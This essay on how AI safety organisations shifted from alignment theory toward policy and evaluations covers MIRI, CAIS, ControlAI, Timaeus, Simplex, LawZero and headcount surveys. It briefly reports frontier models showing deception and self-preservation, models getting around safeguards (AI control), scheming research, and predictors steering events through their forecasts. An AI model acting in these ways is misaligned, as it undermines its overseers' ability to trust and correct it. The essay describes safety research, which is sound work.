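Excluding operations, MIRI spends about 58% of its budget on outreach. Research accounts for more than a quarter of the budget, but most of that now pays for work on treaties and verification rather than the kind of research MIRI did in 2019. MIRI does not publish a separate figure for alignment.

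The projection probably understates spending on outreach. It included $0.6 million to $1 million in new staff costs across the whole organisation in 2026, but the communications team alone had added eight people by March.

MIRI has replaced most of its work, but its total spending has stayed about the same. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, less than in 2020, when its alignment programme was at its largest.

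### Advising on details and campaigning for a halt

An organisation can both advise on policy detail and campaign for a halt, as MIRI does, but the two jobs need different people. An adviser must know how chip tracking would work or which agency has the power to require it, and must be someone officials will call again. A campaigner must hold the attention of people who have never thought about the subject. MIRI accordingly has a team for each, and seeks researchers and former officials for policy advice and writers and spokespeople for campaigning.

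Charity law also treats general calls for a policy differently from support for a specific bill. In June 2026, MIRI urged readers to ask their representatives to "voice support for an international halt". That probably didn't count toward its lobbying limit because there was no bill or treaty to vote on, whereas a technical comment in favour of a particular bill would count. Charities therefore face fewer legal limits when calling for a halt than when supporting a more modest bill, at least until Congress takes up a halt.

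If MIRI has chosen the fixed cap, a budget of $8 million would let it spend up to about $550,000 a year on lobbying. In 2024 a MIRI staff member told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation's charitable status limited its work in Washington. MIRI therefore worked closely with organisations that had more freedom to lobby.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up such an organisation itself. In May 2023 CAIS had published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of scientists and public figures. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues note in *The Problem* (2025) that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

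The statement proposed no policy, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether anyone should stop building such systems. Signing did not commit them to anything. The campaign was ideal for a charity because it could reach millions of people without mentioning a bill.

The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. The California bill addressed the safety of the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it. The fund has also advised the US administration to enforce export controls on AI chips, require more reporting from frontier developers and make it easier for skilled AI workers to immigrate. It wants the United States to gather more intelligence on AI projects abroad and to develop cyber weapons that could deter rivals from pursuing dangerous AI projects.

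The Action Fund and MIRI give officials conflicting advice about China. The Action Fund wants the United States to keep its lead and deter its rivals, while MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a halt together. Both groups worry about extinction and accept that some AI projects are too dangerous for governments to tolerate, but they disagree about whether threats or a treaty are more likely to stop those projects. In April 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team examined deterrence and listed changes that the best-known version would need before it could work.

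CAIS added lobbying to its research and field-building rather than converting as MIRI did. It was still expanding its public-facing work in 2026, when its *AI Safety Newsletter #70* advertised for a head of public engagement.

### Conjecture and ControlAI

After Conjecture's founders decided in 2022 that coordination between developers was possible, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became one of the most visible people in Britain warning that AI could cause human extinction. Conjecture remained a company with technical staff. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy there, founded a separate nonprofit, ControlAI, in 2023.

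ControlAI has much the same goal as MIRI but pursues it more gradually, an approach MIRI decided against in 2024. *A Narrow Path*, the plan ControlAI published that year, begins with a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence, during which governments would build international institutions to oversee AI. In Britain, ControlAI's staff brief members of Parliament individually, then ask each to sign a public statement that acknowledges the risk of extinction and supports binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Binding rules are a much smaller request than a 20-year ban, and a politician can agree to them without accepting the rest of the plan.

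Counted as organisations, ControlAI is a new group that did policy work from the start, and Conjecture is an AI company that only partly changed direction.

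## Groups that stayed with foundational research, including those founded since 2023

While MIRI was parting with its theorists, other people founded four nonprofits to do theoretical research: Orthogonal and Timaeus in 2023, Simplex in 2024 and LawZero in June 2025. All four chose to focus on how AI systems work or how to design safe ones, although Timaeus has since taken on some testing.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

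Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It studies the problem that the cheese-maze experiment exposed, that two networks can earn the same score in training and behave differently afterwards. Timaeus wants to know which network a given set of training data will produce, and how to change the outcome by changing the data.

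It works with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts by spreading probability over every possible setting of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and as data comes in it moves that probability toward the settings that fit. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, a Timaeus paper, set out the central formula. Each solution, meaning a region of settings that all work about equally well, has a "free energy" F, and the learner puts more probability on solutions with lower F. Leaving out smaller terms,

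F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error (loss) per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is.

To define λ, take all the settings near the solution whose loss is within some small amount ε of the solution's own, and measure the volume V(ε) that they fill. Halving ε shrinks this volume. λ is the number of times the volume halves, in the limit as ε goes to zero:

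λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is a² alone, b has no effect. The settings then fill a strip with width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. In ordinary statistical models, λ equals half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far lower, because many changes to the parameters don't change the output.

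The formula favors the solution with the lower λ when losses are equal, by a margin that grows with log n. When the solution with the lower loss has the higher λ, the amount of data determines which is favored. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 10. At 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units to the simple solution's free energy relative to the complex one's, and the lower λ subtracts about 69, so the simple solution gets nearly all the probability. The two are equally probable at roughly 9,100 examples, and after that the complex solution is more probable. Learning should therefore happen in stages, with fairly abrupt moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones.

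Timaeus and collaborators at the University of Melbourne found such stages in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Estimates of λ revealed boundaries between stages even where the loss curve looked smooth. In another experiment, they trained transformers on linear regression problems. When the training set contained a moderate number of different problems, the networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorised answers to those problems. The memorised solution had a lower loss and a higher λ, so the formula predicts that it would appear later.

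However, developers train networks with gradient descent, not ideal Bayesian learning. Gradient descent makes many small corrections to a single setting of the parameters. Wang and Murfet say the match between the two is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, not a theorem.

Their own evidence comes from an attempt to use the theory to choose what a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get a perfect training score by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets, and only its answers on the left-out strings would reveal which method it used. Most networks counted, and their average accuracy on the left-out strings was 31%.

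Wang and Murfet then estimated how giving each training example more weight would change λ for the counting and nesting solutions. Strings that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end stood out because they raised λ for nesting and hardly affected it for counting. When Wang and Murfet added more strings like these and trained 100 new networks, all 100 learned to count, and average accuracy on the left-out strings fell to 0.4%.

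Wang and Murfet also designed strings to push the networks toward nesting by raising λ for counting. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, but not for the reason they had given. The new strings lowered λ for both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. The theory helped them pick useful data but did not predict exactly what the data would do. The experiment is still the closest of Timaeus's results to alignment, because both rules gave the same verdict on every added string and the networks never saw a case in which counting gave the wrong answer.

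The same mathematics can be used to interpret a network as well as to steer it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), also from Timaeus, measures how parts of a network respond to small shifts in the training data and groups together pieces of text that cause similar responses. In a language model with 14 million parameters, the method produced 510 interpretable groups. About half matched features also found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

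In January 2026 Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and was looking for engineers who could scale its experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. It advertised hourly contracts tied to grants lasting six months to a year, and could not promise anything beyond that until it secured more funding.

### Simplex and belief states

Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded Simplex. Shai says in an interview, *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), that after more than a decade in academia, including a postdoc training rats and recording their neural activity, he thought he had some grip on how intelligence works. He then looked at ChatGPT's design and found that the design explained nothing about the system's behaviour. Riechers had worked on computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the limits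 of prediction. Simplex applies it to language models, which developers first train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word.

The central idea is the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an observer gives to the hidden states of a process. For example, one simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, depending on whether the 0, the 1 or the random bit comes next. An observer who knows these rules but starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third. Suppose the first symbol she sees is a 1. It was either the regular 1 or the random bit, which is half as likely. So she gives a probability of two thirds to a random bit coming next and one third to the regular 0. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must have been the random bit, so she knows a 0 comes next.

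Her probabilities over the hidden states are her belief state. In general, write the belief state as a row of probabilities η, and let the matrix T(x) hold the chance of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting the symbol x. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

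Two belief states can give the same forecast for the next symbol and still differ. An observer who has seen a 1 and then a 0 thinks a 0 and a 1 equally likely to come next, as she did at the start, but she now knows that the next symbol is not the random one. If a network trained only to predict the next symbol forgot this difference, its forecasts would get worse a symbol or two later, so the theory implies that a good predictor must keep track of the whole belief state.

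Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) by training a small transformer on the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to, at every position in every possible input. In this network, the residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. They then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional plane in that 64-dimensional space where the activity corresponded to the correct belief states, and they found one in which the fractal was visible.

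A regression with so many dimensions can find patterns that aren't there, so the controls matter. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still produced the fractal on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which rules out the network's design as its source. Shuffling the belief states, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, made the regression map everything to the middle of the triangle.

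In Mess3, belief states and next-symbol forecasts carry the same information, so the network might simply have been storing its forecasts. The experiment's second process rules this out. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states share the same forecast. In the trained network, distances between representations followed distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between forecasts poorly (0.31). The representation was also harder to find, because it emerged only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

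These were tiny systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to compute anything. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further on both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, which both of Simplex's founders co-wrote. They took six open language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, and did not train them. They prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed, and looked for the belief states in its activity. The best fits had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote the relevant part of the activity with values for the right belief state, the model predicted about as well as before, but substituting an unrelated belief state made its predictions much worse.

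The prompts in that experiment were still strings of the letters F, Q and V, and Balcells and colleagues had picked processes that the models could predict well. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) instead hides a variable in passages that read normally, and reports that a model tracks it. Searching a model for belief states that nobody planted has gone less well. In the search of Google's Gemma-2-9B described in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only one candidate passed both a test of prediction and a test of intervention. Researchers never know in advance what to look for in a real chatbot, and according to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the key next step is a method for finding beliefs in a network without that knowledge.

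Simplex's own work since 2024 has mostly extended the theory. One result concerns how transformers update beliefs, since belief updating goes one symbol at a time but attention layers process all the earlier symbols in parallel. Simplex's researchers calculated the distorted shapes that belief updating would produce under that restriction and found them, though not perfectly, after the first attention layer. The Astera Institute, a private research funder in California, pays for the work. On its *AI Safety* page, Astera calls Simplex its largest effort in the area and says it is now scaling the approach to frontier systems. In 2026 Astera was advertising for a senior scientist to join Simplex for $180,000 to $400,000 a year, which suggests that Simplex is in a much more secure position than Timaeus.

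### LawZero and Orthogonal

Timaeus and Simplex study the neural networks that companies already build. LawZero instead proposes building a powerful AI with no goals of its own, and Orthogonal proposes building one with exactly the right goal, specified mathematically.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner of the Turing Award, launched LawZero in Montreal. LawZero (2025) said it was founded because frontier models were already showing deception and self-preservation. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions about what is true or what would happen next, and would not act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the means to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. The aim is to make intelligence as high as possible while keeping the other two low. The system has a generator, which proposes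 hypotheses, and a neutral estimator, which assigns them probabilities.

Ordinary language models learn by imitating what people write, and people write to persuade, to flatter and to protect themselves. LawZero's first remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims about facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that announces its product is safe. The data would record that the company made the announcement, and the predictor would treat the product's safety as an open question.

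The second remedy is meant to keep a predictor from learning to steer the world through its forecasts. A prediction can change what happens, as when a confident forecast that a bank will fail makes depositors run. If training rewarded a predictor based on what happened after people heard its forecasts, it could learn to make forecasts that come true because people hear them. LawZero therefore designs the training so that the predictor gets no feedback about the downstream effects of its predictions, a property it calls consequence invariance. In 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case arguing that a predictor trained this way has no incentive to influence events.

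Such a predictor could guard other AI systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if the probability is too high. This is probably the most practical part of LawZero's plan, because it offers something to companies that keep building agents. One worry is that if the research succeeded, anyone with access to an excellent predictor could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then take that action. The LessWrong essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* likewise objects that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success.

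LawZero is much better funded than the other new groups. It launched with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant took the total past $35 million, and in July NVIDIA donated computing to train parts of the Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). LawZero also has one of the UK government's alignment research grants. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, whereas MIRI's leaders had become less optimistic.

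Tamsin Leake co-founded Orthogonal in Europe in 2023, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts one person there. Orthogonal plans to find a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, then design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. It describes QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) as the best candidate for the goal. QACI starts from a past occasion on which a person received a question and wrote an answer, and defines mathematically what that person would have written in reply to a different question. The AI's goal is then whatever those hypothetical answers specify, so QACI itself does not list what people value. Leake and Persson wrote out most of this in full in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

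The appeal is that nobody would have to infer the goal from a network's behaviour, an inference that misled the makers of the cheese-seeking agent. The second step is the weak point, because the companies' networks do not take their goals as formulas. Even a perfect QACI would be useless until somebody invented a kind of AI that could accept it.

### The older groups and MIRI's theorists

Some groups that did theory before 2023 continued to do so. ARC's theorists stayed when its testing team left to become METR, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ARC under theoretical research with four people. It also lists two people at CORAL, founded in 2017, and five at Dovetail Research, founded in 2022. CORAL and Dovetail both work on agent foundations, the field that MIRI gave up. Redwood Research is a middle case because it stayed technical but turned to AI control, the design of near-term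 safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them.

MIRI's theory team was the largest group working on agent foundations, and when its programme ended in 2024, no organisation took it over and nobody founded a replacement. The 2025 list shows only three active groups in the field, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal, all of which existed before MIRI's team left. They have about eight people among them, so they can't have absorbed many of MIRI's former theorists. Some of those theorists may have continued alone or on small grants, but their work would mostly not appear in a list of organisations.

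### Why they stayed

The groups that kept to theory had heard the same warnings about AI progress as everybody else, but Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, drew a different lesson from them. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI with the steam engine, which people built and sold before they understood it, and which needed a proper science before they could prevent disasters. The comparison only partly supports theory, because inspections and building codes also made boilers safer, and those are closer to what evaluators and policy groups do. Engineers could also learn from each explosion, whereas the founders of the theory groups fear an accident that leaves nobody to learn from it. If such an accident is possible, it is more important to understand a system beforehand, but there is also less time to do so.

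Shai and Riechers argue for foundational research mainly because of what tests can't establish. Shai told Mahalingam that interpretability researchers often can't say whether a finding applies to situations they haven't tried. Evaluations have the same problem, as Apollo Research found when it moved its main effort from testing models to the science of scheming. A theory that connects training data to internal structure would give some grounds for making predictions about a model nobody has built yet. Riechers also hopes it would settle the argument about how dangerous AI is, since informed people now disagree about whether superintelligence is more likely to end in extinction or flourishing and have no agreed facts to appeal to.

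Leake argued that people should start alignment research immediately. If half of all possible futures have gone wrong within ten years, she reasoned, many go wrong much sooner, and a researcher who spends the first five years preparing contributes nothing in those. Orthogonal expected to make significant progress in "months to years". It reasons backwards, writing down an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives and then working on whatever that story requires. Under this approach, testing current models is worth doing first only if such a story requires it.

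The usual objection to this work is that, despite these reasons to want a theory, one may not arrive in time to affect the models companies are building. Timaeus shared this worry from the start. Its first progress update listed as a main uncertainty whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether its predictions would hold for realistic models.

By early 2025 Timaeus could estimate λ in models with billions of parameters, often from only a few hundred samples. It had also chosen projects with different timelines, so that some could produce results soon. With the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), it was building a test of whether a model does well on an evaluation through general ability or memorisation, and studying how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them. Money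 was part of the reason. After donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund funded only part of a proposal, Timaeus skipped to the last of its planned projects, which was on evaluations. This was a small step toward the work that funders and governments were asking for, since Timaeus's founding announcement had already promised tests of this kind.

Timaeus also said in early 2025 that it aimed to show concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. The bracket experiment came out about a year later and used three-layer networks. The other main experiment in the same paper used a language model with three million parameters. By changing the weight of certain training text, Wang and Murfet could nearly prevent the growth of one well-understood circuit, or speed it up. At the time, correcting a real flaw, such as a reward model's preference for certain formatting, was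 still listed as a near-term application. Work on interpreting large models has advanced faster than work on steering them. Simplex is in a similar position. Its theory now holds in real language models, but mainly for patterns that researchers supplied themselves.

Another reply is that AI could speed up foundational research. Timaeus expected research automation to start speeding up both its theory and its experiments in 2025. If AI systems that can do mathematics take on much of the labour, an agenda that looked like twenty years' work might take far less time, though people would still need to have already chosen the right questions and laid the groundwork. The most mathematical groups benefit most, because their work needs the least access to the companies' own models. Automation would also speed up work on making AI more capable.

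In a comment on Simplex's progress report, one reader asked whether work on belief geometry might contribute more to building powerful AI than to making it safe. This concern applies more strongly to Timaeus, because a method for choosing what a network learns could help any developer build a stronger network. Apollo Research at first kept its interpretability work private for this reason, but Timaeus and Simplex publish theirs.

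## How large the shift was

The groups in the last three sections moved in different directions, so we can't tell from individual cases which direction was most common. Stephen McAleese has counted the whole field twice. In round numbers, he found 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, and 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025. Non-technical work here covers governance research, policy and advocacy. Its share rose from 25% to about 45%, even though technical work doubled. Of the roughly 700 FTEs the field added in those three years, about 400 were non-technical.

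### How McAleese built the lists

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. He used staff pages where they existed, asked people at the organisations, and otherwise relied on publications and LinkedIn. He then added, as "Other", about 80 people who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but belonged to none of the listed organisations.

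The estimate was 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). Other estimates from 2022 put the technical number between 100 and 200, and one reader argued that the non-technical number was nearer 55, partly because the estimate included CSET, which isn't focused on AI safety.

In 2025 McAleese used Google's Gemini to find organisations, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of their staff worked on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The published non-technical table lists slightly fewer organisations, and its rows add up to 489 FTEs.

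Both lists include AI companies, and the 2025 list also includes government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Excluding all of these makes little difference. The remaining organizations had about 222 technical and 66 non-technical FTEs in 2022, and 463 and 384 in 2025, so the non-technical share rose from 23% to 45%.

### How much of the rise is real

Some of the growth comes from better searching. The breakdown below comes from matching the two lists row by row, which takes some judgement because names change.

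| Source of the change | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| Net growth of groups on both lists | +26 | +90 |
| Groups new since 2023 | +238 | +190 |
| Policy staff at MIRI and CAIS | – | +10 |
| Older groups that the 2022 list missed | +143 | +123 |
| People outside any listed group, whom the 2025 list omits | −80 | −10 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

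About 30% of the apparent non-technical growth comes from 123 FTEs at organisations that already existed in 2022 but that McAleese had not counted, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The same problem inflates the apparent technical growth, but the second list also has no "Other" row for independent researchers and students, which has the opposite effect.

A fairer comparison uses only the groups McAleese named both times. Their technical staff grew only from 197 to about 220, while their non-technical staff more than doubled, from 76 to 166, raising the non-technical share from 28% to 43%. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew from 10 to 40 staff, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, grew from 4 to 20.

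Even these figures need correcting. McAleese's count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge rises from 4 people to 25, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 work on the risks in question. His count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley falls from 25 to 10, but someone there put the true number at about 18. With both corrections, the share in 2025 falls to about 39%. A rise of about 10 percentage points among the established groups therefore looks like a fairly safe estimate. A rise of 20 points for the whole field is possible, but that depends on what McAleese missed in 2022.

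His charts can't settle how large the shift was, because he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 headcount in every year since it began. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, gets 40 people in 2018, four times the number he had counted there in 2022. On that assumption, the field already had 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs in 2022, a non-technical share of 43%, and almost no shift happened. But the method would hide a shift, because a policy group that quadrupled after ChatGPT would appear to have always been large.

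The growth rates have the same weakness. McAleese's models put growth at about 21% a year for technical FTEs and 30% for non-technical ones. Going from 86 to 489 in three years would require growth of 78% a year. The 30% figure is probably too low because it depends on the inflated early headcounts, and the 78% figure is too high because the first list omits some groups.

Google Scholar profiles provide evidence that doesn't depend on either list. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their profiles, and in 2025 he found more than 300. People choose their own tags, so a tag can spread because it is fashionable, and many of the 300 presumably don't work on catastrophic risk. But the tag probably wouldn't have spread nearly sevenfold if the subject had hardly grown.

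The counts also omit many academics who work on safety outside self-described AI safety organisations. A commenter noted that many Chinese institutes are missing too, including some that explicitly use the AI safety label. Adding these groups would probably lower the non-technical share, although the counts leave out university policy scholars as well.

### Testing and theory within the technical total

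The 2022 list had no organisation devoted to evaluations. It listed two researchers at ARC, where Barnes's team then worked. The 2025 list has 100 FTEs in its evaluations category, about one in six of the technical total, all at organisations it dates to 2023: 31 at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at the UK government's institute. Evaluators and non-technical staff combined, a rough measure of testing and policy work, rose from about a quarter of the field in 2022 to just over half in 2025. Excluding companies and governments, the 2025 figure is 51%.

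Agent foundations shrank from perhaps 17 people in 2022 to 8 after losing MIRI's 10 FTEs, while the total for technical AI safety doubled. Foundational research more broadly grew, with Timaeus, Simplex, LawZero and Orthogonal adding 21 FTEs between them, though METR alone has more.

Most of the new technical work fell outside testing and theory. Interpretability groups founded in 2023 or later have 65 FTEs, more than METR and Apollo combined, with 44 of them at Goodfire and Transluce. Much of the rest is security, or work on making today's language models behave as intended.

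These categories are crude because each list assigns an organisation to only one. All 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs are listed under interpretability, although the company also has teams for control and for alignment evaluations. FAR.AI's 15 are listed under miscellaneous research, so any testing they do isn't counted as evaluation work. The founding years are also imprecise. McAleese dates Palisade Research to 2024, but it was publishing demonstrations in October 2023.

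### Conversion and entry

Finding out who switched means tracing the groups that existed in 2022 through the same lists to see where they were three years later. McAleese's two counts give the following for the six technical groups from the first section.

| Group | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 | 5 | Advocacy |
| ARC | 2 | 4 | Theoretical research |
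| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 | AI control |
| Conjecture | 10 | 10 | Miscellaneous technical research |
| CAIS | 10 | 5 and 5 | Miscellaneous technical research, and advocacy |
| FAR.AI | 10 | 15 | Miscellaneous technical research |

MIRI is the only group on the lists that left technical work. CAIS became half research and half advocacy, if the numbers are right, which fits its history of adding advocacy to research. Two other technical groups closed in 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, but neither became a policy organisation. Bowman himself moved into testing at a company, Anthropic, where he now leads alignment evaluations.

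By this count, conversion accounts for about 10 FTEs, 5 at MIRI and 5 at CAIS, and entry accounts for about 155. Of the 155, 50 are at METR and Apollo, and about 105 are at policy and advocacy groups that started in 2023 or later, including 20 at the protest group PauseAI, 14 at SaferAI and 10 at ControlAI. The 105 excludes MIRI and the British, European and American government bodies. Including the government bodies raises entry to 290.

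The lists understate conversion. Their figure of five for MIRI is too low, since its communications staff alone exceeded that by the end of 2025. They also miss partial moves. Even on the generous assumption that half the staff at FAR.AI, Redwood and Apart Research had moved to testing by 2025, conversion would rise by about 28 FTEs, to only a fifth of the combined total. Counting METR as a converted part of ARC would add more, 31 FTEs, but ARC was so small that only a handful of those people can have come from it.

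Much of the growth fits neither description. Established policy groups added 90 FTEs (nearer 70 after the Leverhulme correction), but they had always done policy work, and nobody there changed their mind about alignment research. Any explanation of the shift that starts from disillusioned researchers has to account for how few of the new jobs were at groups of such researchers.

This is a count of organisations, though, so a researcher who gave up on theory in 2023 and joined a new evaluator counts as entry. So does a student who would have gone into theory in 2019 but joined a new policy group.

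### Other surveys

The best check on the technical half is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 papers and posts, nearly all from the year to November 2025, into research agendas and estimates a range of FTEs for most agendas. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. They left out policy, so the review can't be used to check whether the non-technical share rose.

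The review mostly agrees with McAleese on the technical side. Evaluations were "so massive" in 2025 that the reviewers gave them a top-level section for the first time. That section lists 183 papers and posts, including 57 on red-teaming (attacking models to find out how they fail) and 34 on capability tests, and each of those two agendas has more than 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The theory section lists 65 papers and posts. Most theory agendas have an estimated 1 to 10 FTEs, and the ranges add up to between 14 and 73, with no estimate for general agent foundations. Interpretability has 202 papers and posts, more than evaluations, which suggests that testing had not taken over technical safety research.

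Arb Research's headcounts differ from McAleese's because they include anyone at an AI company or university who works on an agenda, and can count the same person under several agendas. Its ranges therefore can't be added up to a total number of people. The series also can't show a trend in the mix of work. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and the reviewers say this is partly because they looked harder. They estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21% for technical staff. At 20% a year, technical work would have grown by about 73% in three years.

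The review also shows how much the answer depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The reviewers count more than 500 FTEs working "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the everyday work at AI companies of training models to give better answers. McAleese counts only 90 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. Adding 500 more would lower the non-technical share of the field in 2025 to about 31%, but it would also count a lot of ordinary product development as safety work. This problem mostly doesn't arise for independent groups, because they don't train the big models.

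There are few counts for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, judged that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which indicates the field's size but not its mix of work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a more careful attempt that spring for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The work involved several weeks of trying to find every organisation in the field, in policy as well as research, and estimating its headcount and yearly spending, almost entirely from public information. The notes omit the totals, which MATS was expected to publish in a formal report later that year. Spending figures would be useful alongside headcounts because a small technical group that rents a lot of computing can cost more than a larger policy group. But the survey took place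 just before a large inflow of new money in 2026, so its figures will date quickly.

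## The view that too little time is left for long research programmes

Some people argue that a theory of alignment that takes ten years to work out will not help if dangerous AI arrives in five, so the field should concentrate on work that produces results within one to three years. When MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024, it said it had grown more doubtful that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises many alignment researchers for doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models".

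Charbel-Raphaël put this view most bluntly in a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025). He wrote that if only months or a few years remain, "every hour spent on deep theory with no immediate application" is an hour taken from safety work on existing systems or from governance. He thought short timelines cut the usefulness of theory by "probably a factor of 10".

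### The arithmetic

Let L be the years a programme needs before anyone can use its results, and T the years until dangerous AI arrives. If the results are worth V when they come in time and nothing otherwise, the programme's expected value is V × P(T > L).

Suppose that dangerous AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. T then follows an exponential distribution, and if its median is m years,

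P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m)

| Median years until dangerous AI | 10-year programme finishes in time | 3-year programme finishes in time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |

With a nine-year median, the ten-year programme is still the better choice if its results would be worth more than 1.7 times those of the three-year programme. With a three-year median, they would have to be worth five times as much. Some theorists would choose the ten-year programme even then, because they expect quick work to produce only partial safeguards that a superhuman system could get around. Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten matches the bottom row, where the long programme keeps a tenth of the value it would have with unlimited time.

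The exponential distribution has a long tail, so it gives slow programmes some chance of finishing before dangerous AI arrives. But someone who is sure that dangerous AI will arrive in two to five years should give a ten-year programme no chance of finishing in time.

Estimates of L, the time the research needs, are rarer than estimates of T, the time left. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares alignment with past projects by person-years of effort and judges it harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that the field is 10–20% done. If effort keeps growing at 21% a year, which is McAleese's estimate of the growth in technical staff, the rest would take roughly 8 to 12 years. Doubling the growth rate would cut that to about 6 to 8 years. The essay recommends more than doubling it, and gaining extra time if possible.

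MIRI's timelines in 2023 were close to those in the table's top row. That autumn it polled most of its researchers on how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most answers were under ten years, and the median was 9. One answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6.

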